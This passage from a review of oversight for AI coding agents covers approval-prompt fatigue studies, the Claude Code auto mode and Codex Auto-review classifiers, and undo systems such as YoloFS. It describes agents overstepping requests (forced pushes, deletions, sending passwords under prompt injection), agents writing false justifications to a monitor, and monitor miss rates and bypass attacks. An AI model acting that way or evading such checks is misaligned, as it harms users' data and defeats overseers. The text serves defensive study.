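More information also made people refuse more harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and these approval rates stayed the same, the most detailed prompt would make people refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people had good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

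For coding agents, the result supports approval prompts that show what a command will affect, such as the contents of the script it runs or the commits it will overwrite. However, the experiment did not include shell commands, whose effects are harder to determine in advance. Reading the extra detail took about twice as long as reading the short description, which suggests including it only in a small number of important prompts.

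In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from an experiment on whether 303 people noticed deception that reached them through an agent. Many people missed it. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and evidence that is quick to check, and they report that practice with simulated attacks made people more cautious.

### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

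If people miss dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, they should do better when a program removes the prompts for harmless actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways to handle permissions. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

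One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 unrequested ones. A third group of 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

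| Permission design | Average number of prompts | Average time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model removes some prompts | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

The model saved some time by removing prompts, but it did not make people noticeably better at refusing the remaining ones. The small difference in blocking between the first two groups may be due to chance. Eighteen prompts in a couple of minutes are also too few to test for the fatigue that might develop over a day's work.

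The users' own rules did worse mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. After adjustment, rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did. This difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and model review did not. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, but the original randomized sample gave a similar result. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

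Likewise, a rule that makes a coding agent ask for approval before every push still depends on the user to notice a bad push. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, which also found that the oversight method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

Some of Yan's participants may have wanted the unrequested actions, so Yan's figures are not error rates. For example, 88 percent of the group asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, people in Yan's and Hossain and colleagues' experiments stopped a much larger share of the planted actions than Anthropic's testers did. In both experiments, those actions were common and participants had little to do except judge them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many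 ordinary prompts while they worked on code, which is closer to a developer's situation. But the experiments also differed in their participants, prompts and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rarity of dangerous actions.

### Checking partway through a task

Zhou and colleagues measured how much time intermediate checks save when an agent makes ordinary mistakes. They tested the checking schedule from their model on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked, none of which involved coding. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the agent's assumed chance of getting each step right was 87.5, 91 and 93 percent respectively. At those rates, only about a third of tasks would finish without an error.

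Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The content changed between the two trials, but the agent made its error at the same point.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54 percent less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The reduction was 17 percent for shopping, 7 percent for image editing and 16 percent for Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference. Seventy-seven percent disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

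Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29 percent when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2 percent when it made the mistake in the middle. They added 4.5 percent when the mistake came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work left to redo. These results add experimental support for approving a coding agent's plan.

The average time saving probably overstates the benefit for a reliable agent. The comparison covers only tasks in which something went wrong, because each participant's one trial without an error had no matching trial under the other condition. When nothing goes wrong, intermediate checks only take up time. The comparison also counts time spent waiting for the agent, which made up 78 percent of the average task and matters less to a developer with other work to do.

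Zhou and colleagues did not test approval of every step, so participants' preference for intermediate checks does not show that they would want constant prompts. Participants were also poor judges of where they needed checks. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it.

### Watching the agent and reviewing its finished work

Users can also watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied people supervising agents that click and type on web pages in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Supervision helped people avoid manipulative page designs, partly because they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They focused on the agent's actions and could miss manipulative parts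 of the page that the agent had not touched.

Reviewing afterwards avoids this divided attention, but people miss errors in finished work too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect the checks didn't detect. Participants readily recognized faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the other kind of defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not expose the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

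This experiment tested code review, so its results can't be compared directly with the detection rates for permission prompts. But it shows why a developer who reviews afterwards shouldn't rely on reading the code and seeing the existing tests pass. A test written for the behavior the developer asked for can reveal a defect that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided the agent hasn't changed the test's expected answer.

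A record of the agent's steps may not help much either. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong. It used green check marks to show which requirements were supposedly satisfied, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect check marks contributed to the false confidence.

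## Tests of software that approves actions in the user's place

An approval classifier does not tire, and its checks don't take up the user's attention. Under the break-even condition, a classifier that misses many harmful actions is still worth running if it rarely blocks harmless ones. It is less clear whether a classifier can replace a person who reads each command carefully, or whether it makes irreversible actions safe enough to leave unattended. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their own systems, and several outside groups have tested those systems.

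### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's harness puts each action through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a rule for every command that begins with `python`. A narrow rule for the test command still works.
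2. Actions that only read files pass freely, and so do edits inside the project folder, except edits to certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to lean toward blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier receives the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides.
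5. If the second answer is also to block, the harness sends the refusal back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user answers prompts again.

Edits in the project skip the classifier because the user can inspect them later through version control. Auto mode therefore leaves most of the code for the user to review afterwards and uses the classifier to check commands before they run.

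If the classifier returns no usable answer, Anthropic's harness denies the action. The harness originally ended a scripted run when it reached the limit on denials, but now it denies the action and lets the agent continue.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra checks. The first agent's instructions appear where the second agent would normally see a user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. The classifier checks the task when the first agent hands it over, each action while the second agent works, and the whole record at the end. If the final check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

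### What the classifier receives

The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the results of those calls and the agent's explanations. Anthropic's reason for removing the explanations is that an agent partway through a task may write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user has already agreed to a deletion, and the classifier might accept it.

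Tool results can contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a file or web page so that the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. These instructions can't mislead a classifier that never receives them, and the classifier can usually stop the attack without them. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to a website, the classifier receives the command and can find no request for it in the user's messages.

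Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record without them is easier to judge and gives the agent's own view of events less influence. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

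Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some information. The classifier now also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, where users write standing instructions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or a private repository.

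A separate program scans the tool results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any. To succeed, an attack must evade this scan or overcome its warning, redirect the agent, and produce a command that the classifier accepts as part of the user's request.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the fast filter alone and then together with the second, reasoned judgement, using three sets of actions. The first set contained harmless actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 dangerous actions, also from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something the user had not authorized. For example, a user might say "cancel my job", and the agent might try to delete the job with the most similar name. The third set contained artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

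| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second judgement | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second judgement can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it was bound to reduce false alarms and increase misses. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it prevents about 780 needless refusals for each additional harmful action it lets through. If each needless refusal wastes 30 seconds, the second judgement saves time overall as long as the average harmful action takes less than about six and a half hours to repair.

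By that estimate, the filter alone would be the better choice for work where mistakes do serious harm. But it would reach the limit of twenty refusals after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would then have to answer prompts again. With the second judgement, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

The miss rate of 17 percent is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed 9. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier would let through one harmful action in every 11,000 actions at the low end of that interval and one in every 3,300 at the high end. The false alarm rate of 0.4 percent is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 actions, and its interval is about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether those 10,000 actions include file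 reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If they do, the false alarm rate among the actions it reviews is higher.

The true miss rate may also be higher than 17 percent. Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier receives, and a system usually does better on cases that its designers worked with. In addition, every case involves an action that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

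Anthropic calls 17 percent a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its later experiment, in which the classifier did far better than paid testers, is consistent with this because most of those testers evidently did not check carefully.

### Vague requests and consent

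In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but treated something the user had said as permission for it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes a set of changes for merging). That request didn't mention overwriting the branch's history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every version did more harm than good.

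The current rules are stricter. A message that lifts a block must name the dangerous detail, such as the branch of a forced push, and normally covers only one action. Anthropic's August article doesn't include a new miss rate for real cases of overreach, so it is unclear how much the stricter rules have helped.

Users can also state limits, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But it rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything the agent must never do.

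*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access different defenses leave open, also showed that the user's own words affect auto mode's decisions. When the instruction to make a tool call was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested, because it is designed to treat a user's request as authorization. To get its verdict on particular calls, the study had to put the instruction in the agent's background instructions instead. A user who pastes text from an unknown source into the conversation may therefore be authorizing any instructions it contains.

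### Outside tests and who paid for them

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Of these, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that figure includes attacks used to strengthen the classifier, so the results on attacks Anthropic never received are better evidence of improvement.

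The figures come from Anthropic. Apollo's short account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives none, and neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo sells a monitoring product and offers such tests to other developers. Its account raises several problems that the pilot did not settle. One is how to get a user's informed consent without interrupting a task that runs for hours or days. Another is when a classifier should block a risky change. Blocking it when the agent writes it may stop harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to step in.

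Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83 percent succeeded.

This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the mode had almost nothing to stop. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time, or about 2 times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. The test gives clearer evidence that Auto-review helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access, and Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42.

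Ten repetitions of one scenario also tell us less than ten different scenarios would. If we count only the 72 scenarios, zero successful attacks is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

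An attacker who studies auto mode itself may do better. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he claims works 80 percent of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The attack shows that the zero in the commissioned test is not a general guarantee, though it doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary work. Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

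### How Codex's Auto-review compares

When Auto-review is on, Codex sends requests to go beyond its sandbox to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, says that this changes only who answers the requests and does not widen the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. It therefore interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction at about 200-fold.

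| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads and edits in the project | Whatever the sandbox allows, including commands |
| Information for the reviewing model | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Harmless actions refused | 0.4% of real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
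| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The error rates in the table don't show which product is safer. OpenAI wrote artificial cases of overreach because its ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous ones, and artificial cases may be easier or harder than real ones. It also counted every refusal of a user-approved request as a false alarm. Since people also approve dangerous commands, some of those refusals may have been correct.

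The main difference in design is that OpenAI's reviewer also receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but rarely does. The reviewer can therefore work out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't. However, the extra information also exposes it to planted text and to the agent's account of its own work. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 99.3 percent of artificial prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate fell to 90.2 percent when the tests also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

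They also found cases in which somebody could mislead Auto-review into approving a command, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review can't catch harm that stays inside the sandbox because it doesn't review actions there, so the choice of sandbox is especially important. If a folder with the only copy of some data is inside the sandbox, the agent can delete it without review.

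When Auto-review refuses an action the user wants, the user can select it and approve one more attempt. The reviewer then checks the request again, with a note that the user approved it, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. When refusals reach the limit, Codex stops the agent's current turn, while auto mode goes back to asking the user.

### Judging a command by what it does

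Both products decide before the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is difficult, using the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the program again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. The same command text removes only the build files in one of the paper's two examples, but removes the source code and the project's history in the other.

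The Caper system runs each command in a container and records what it does. Before the agent receives any output, a separate model gets a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted, and checks whether these effects fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

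One study compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on two sets of tasks. In 682 tasks where the obvious way to fulfil a request would cause harm, 6.7 percent ended in harm with Caper and between 14.8 and 21.2 percent with the other systems. In another 102 tasks, an ordinary command started a tool with hidden destructive code. The harm rates were 7.8 percent for Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 percent for the others. Each of these tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1 percent of the harmless versions, while approvers that judged the text tended to block both versions or neither.

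Wu and colleagues built the second set to contain the kind of harm that Caper detects, so the large gap is no surprise. The gap also doesn't show how often such tools turn up in real projects. Each system attempted each task only once. To test auto mode, they ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and used another company's agent, so the result doesn't give the error rate of Anthropic's product.

Still, the comparison supports the limited conclusion that a classifier can't reliably judge a command from its text when the danger is in the code the command starts. Running the command in a container first solves this only for effects that stay there. Caper cannot take back data that has already left, so Wu and colleagues switched off outside network access and let the approver judge the attempted connections. A push or an email still needs a decision before it happens.

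### Learning when to ask

Auto mode and Auto-review start from general policies that companies and users can adjust. Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, instead describe a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask. The harness first applies fixed rules that the agent can never override, such as a ban on editing a certain folder. It then gives each remaining action a score between 0 and 1, using logistic regression:

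score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

The thirteen values of *x* describe the action, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how confident the model is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The weights *w* start from the designers' assumptions, and after each decision the program adjusts them slightly toward what the developer chose. In the designers' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. The agent therefore asks more often about parts of the project where the developer has refused several actions, and less often where the developer has repeatedly approved them.

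The evaluation covered only two programming tasks, with 11 write operations in total, and two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive. Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions for each developer, repeated three times. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions with the same preferences. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then judged which operations should have led to a question.

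For the cautious developer, the judge considered four questions necessary. Hedwig asked all four plus two unnecessary ones, while Claude Code asked two of the four and no others. For the permissive developer, the judge considered no questions necessary. Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

This shows that Hedwig can behave differently for different developers, but it provides very little evidence about whether Hedwig asks at the right times. Its advantage comes from two operations in a single run. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40 percent, even if the judge was always right. No real developer took part, and Hedwig started with a record of past decisions that Claude Code didn't have. The comparison also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Shukla and colleagues call the results illustrative and not statistically conclusive.

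A larger test would also have to account for careless approvals. In the evaluation, Hedwig took an approval rate of at least 90 percent on past actions as a sign that a developer wanted fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of their prompts, so the average user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also considers how carefully a developer reviews changes, which may help, but a test on simulated developers can't show whether that is enough to distinguish trust from fatigue.

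### From research idea to default setting

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as they stood in April. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. The survey found "zero production adoption" of risk-adaptive screening, in which software estimates the risk of each action and asks a person only about the dangerous ones. Wang, Li and Tian noted that Codex came close, because its sandbox determined which actions needed approval.

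This was already doubtful when the survey appeared. Anthropic had first released auto mode in March, as a research preview for its Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. By August auto mode was the default on most of Anthropic's plans. Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation and may have missed a preview or a release so close to their cut-off date.

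On a strict reading, however, part of the survey's finding still holds. The finding concerned a system that sends dangerous actions to a person. Auto mode normally sends a refusal to the agent, and prompts a person only after repeated refusals or when a rule requires it. The companies shipped something closer to another design that the survey had also found only in research papers, in which a model compares each action with the user's request.

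Wang and colleagues treated the absence of such products as evidence that agent developers had learned from experience to keep people in charge of these decisions. That argument is much weaker now that two of the largest developers have adopted classifiers to make them. But their adoption doesn't show that the classifiers are safe, since both companies also had commercial reasons to reduce interruptions.

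Another of their arguments, which doesn't depend on what companies sell, is that some requests leave out information only the user has, so a more capable model can't supply it. Anthropic's published misses fit this description. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches without saying whether that includes the shared ones, the classifier may find no answer in the conversation. It can block the deletion, but somebody still has to ask the user which branches they meant.

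## Tests of undo, and the conditions for fixing problems afterwards

When a user or a classifier lets a harmful action through, the damage depends on how much of the effect the developer can reverse. A good recovery method reduces the repair time in the break-even condition, sometimes from days to seconds, so fewer actions are worth checking in advance. But each method can reverse only certain kinds of change, and these differ between products.

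### What version control and snapshots restore

Git can restore any committed version of a file. It has no copy of uncommitted work, files outside the project, or files the developer has told it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that ignored files are often the large or sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete unless a sandbox protects it. A copy on a server solves that problem, provided the agent can't overwrite it too.

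Many coding agents also save snapshots of their own. Claude Code saves one before each message from the user, who can later restore the files, the conversation or both. It keeps the files from the 100 most recent snapshots in a session, and by default it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that rewinding misses:

- changes that a shell command made to files
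- most edits by subagents, which are agents that handle part of the work for the main one
- most edits by the user or by another session running at the same time
- edits to symbolic or hard links, which are file names that share their contents with another place on the disk

The gap in undo for shell commands matters most because their effects are also the hardest to predict. Auto mode partly makes up for this by sending shell commands to the classifier. But if the classifier wrongly allows a command that deletes files, rewinding won't restore them.

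Other products have similar gaps. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, a guide to the code editor VS Code, warns that restoring a snapshot does not reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. The editor's list of pending edits also leaves out changes made by terminal commands, so a user who reviews only that list can miss them. Gemini CLI can copy the project into a separate Git repository, but according to Google's *Checkpointing*, the feature is off by default. Roo Code's snapshots leave out files that Git ignores. Kiro deletes its snapshots when the session ends, so they can't help with a mistake discovered the next day.

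An agent's designers can close part of this gap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that logs the old contents of every file its own tools change. That log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also saves the project to a hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files.

Rewinding can also remove work the user wanted to keep. GitHub gives conflicting descriptions of how it works in Copilot's command-line tool. On one page, GitHub says that rewinding restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since, but also warns that it restores the whole workspace, discards manual edits and deletes new files. GitHub repeats the warning in a separate guide and adds that users cannot undo a rewind. One description may apply to an older version, but committing manual edits before rewinding protects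 them either way.

Restoring the files may not be enough if a program is still running. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some sandboxes undo file edits but leave running programs as they were. A development server could then keep using a setting that is no longer in any file. DeltaBox avoids this by saving the files and the programs' memory together.

If the user rewinds the conversation along with the files, the agent loses its record of the mistake and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both but carries over information from the failed attempt.

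### Separate copies, containers and backups

A worktree is a second working folder for the same Git repository, with its own files and branch. Agents in separate worktrees don't change each other's files, and the user can discard a bad attempt by deleting its folder. However, all the worktrees share one history and one remote server, according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*. In the date-handling example, a forced push from a worktree would destroy the colleague's commits as easily as one from the main folder. A worktree also doesn't stop a command from changing files elsewhere on the machine. Ignored files are a problem here too, because they stay behind when the user moves a Codex session between a worktree and the main folder, according to OpenAI's *Worktrees*.

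A disposable container isolates the agent's work more. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes cloud sessions that run in an isolated environment with their own clone of the repository. If the agent deletes everything there, the original repository is unharmed and the user loses only work not saved elsewhere. But deleting a container can't reverse a push or a leak.

Databases need their own backups. Replit, whose agent builds and hosts applications, includes the development database in its snapshots, but rolling back leaves that database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. Restoring the production database is a separate procedure. If the agent changed both the code and the structure of the database, rolling back only the code may leave an application that can't read its own data. Restoring a production database returns the data to an earlier moment, so any orders that customers placed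 after that moment disappear unless somebody recovers them separately.

### How long common actions take to undo

The table sorts common actions by how long they usually take to reverse, assuming somebody notices the problem right away. The times are rough estimates.

| Action | Time to undo | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a committed file | Seconds | The last commit |
| Make a bad commit on a local branch | Seconds | The earlier commit, which Git still has |
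| Overwrite a colleague's commits with a forced push | Minutes to hours | Somebody who still has a copy |
| Change programs or settings across the machine | Minutes to hours | A record of the earlier versions and settings |
| Damage a production database | Hours | A recent backup, and a way to recover newer data |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Impossible | Nothing reliable |
| Send a message or publish a package | Impossible | A correction or a new version can only limit the harm |
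| Leak a credential | Impossible | A replacement credential can only prevent further use |

Preparation can move an action from one group to another. A developer can recover a deleted file in seconds if Git has it, or in an hour or two if it is in last night's backup. Without either, the file is gone. So a harness can't determine how serious a deletion would be from the command alone.

Other actions can't be undone however well the developer prepares. ContextStream, a small vendor of agent software, warns users that undoing file changes after `npm publish` doesn't unpublish the package.

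### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues built a system that keeps an agent's file changes reversible regardless of which command made them. YoloFS, which they presented in 2026 at the operating systems conference SOSP, is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's disk. It handles a session as follows:

1. The agent runs a command and can read and change files as usual. YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the originals on the disk untouched. Zhong and colleagues call this staging.
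2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted.
3. If the agent finds a change that doesn't fit the task, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. When the agent has finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the disk. The agent can't make this decision itself.

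YoloFS keeps the new contents in a folder of numbered files. A map in memory connects each file path to one of those numbered files, to a location on the original disk, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file. YoloFS can therefore rename a large file by changing only the map, without copying the contents.

YoloFS records every change to the map in a journal, and a snapshot is a marker in that journal. After each marker, the first change to a file staged before it creates a new numbered copy, so the earlier version survives. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS works out the map as it stood at that marker and restores it.

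Suppose the agent compiles a program and then runs a cleanup script that deletes the source folder. The folder is still on the disk, but the map marks it as deleted. Returning to the snapshot taken after the compilation removes that mark. YoloFS keeps the journal entries for the abandoned step, so the user can later see what the script did, and the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake.

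*Parallax* (2026) saves the affected files or records only before an action that it classifies as destructive. This takes less storage but depends on recognizing destructive actions in advance, which is hard when a script hides a deletion. YoloFS stages every file change, so it doesn't need to predict which ones are dangerous.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. Each file or folder can have one of five rules:

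- allow all access
- ask before any access
- allow reading but ask before writing
- allow reading only
- deny all access

A file without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest folder above it. When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file and the type of access. The user can answer once or turn the answer into a rule, so they can add rules during the session instead of predicting everything the agent will need. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

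In the earlier example of a malicious dependency, YoloFS would not prompt the user about the ordinary `cargo build` command. It would prompt them when the dependency's script tried to read the SSH key, and a question about that specific file is much easier to answer correctly than one about the build command.

These features had little effect on speed. In a test based on real development work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about as long as the standard Linux file system, except that it needed 3.5 extra seconds at the end to apply more than 100,000 staged files.

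### Whether agents notice hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. In some tasks the agent could discover the harmful instructions by reading a short script. In others the instructions were several files away from the command, or inside a compiled program without source code. Nobody told the agent to look for damage.

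Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behavior. In the remaining two tasks, a command reset configuration files and the agent judged the new contents reasonable. All the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

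Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other one. Gemini let it happen in 9 tasks and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex asked each time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but didn't mention the hidden effects.

A list of what a command changed evidently helps an agent catch obvious damage, but how much it helps in practice is unclear. Zhong and colleagues designed the tasks themselves and kept the projects to 10 to 41 lines of code so that the agent could inspect them easily, so the tasks were not a fair sample of real accidents. Even if they had been, 8 successes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 94 percent. A build in a large project may change thousands of files, which would make one deleted source file harder to notice. However, the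 tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may notice more.

The test also doesn't show whether users would have caught the 3 mistakes that the agent accepted, because a program answered the permission prompts and no person reviewed the staged changes. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed defects in finished code, and a plausible-looking configuration file could be just as hard to judge. YoloFS gives the user a chance to reject such a change, but it doesn't prevent the harm if the user approves it.

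In addition, all 11 tasks involved deleting or overwriting files. None tested whether YoloFS stops a command from stealing a secret.

### Fewer prompts on routine tasks

In a second experiment, agents carried out 112 simple tasks such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were in the project, some were outside it, and others were links that led outside. A program stood in for the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" wherever it could.

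| | Tasks completed correctly | Prompts per task | Prompts per task inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission prompts by more than half without reducing its success rate. Nearly all the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't need to prompt because the user can still reject the changes. The high success rate suggests that the agent rarely undid harmless changes by mistake, although these single-step tasks gave it little reason to undo anything.

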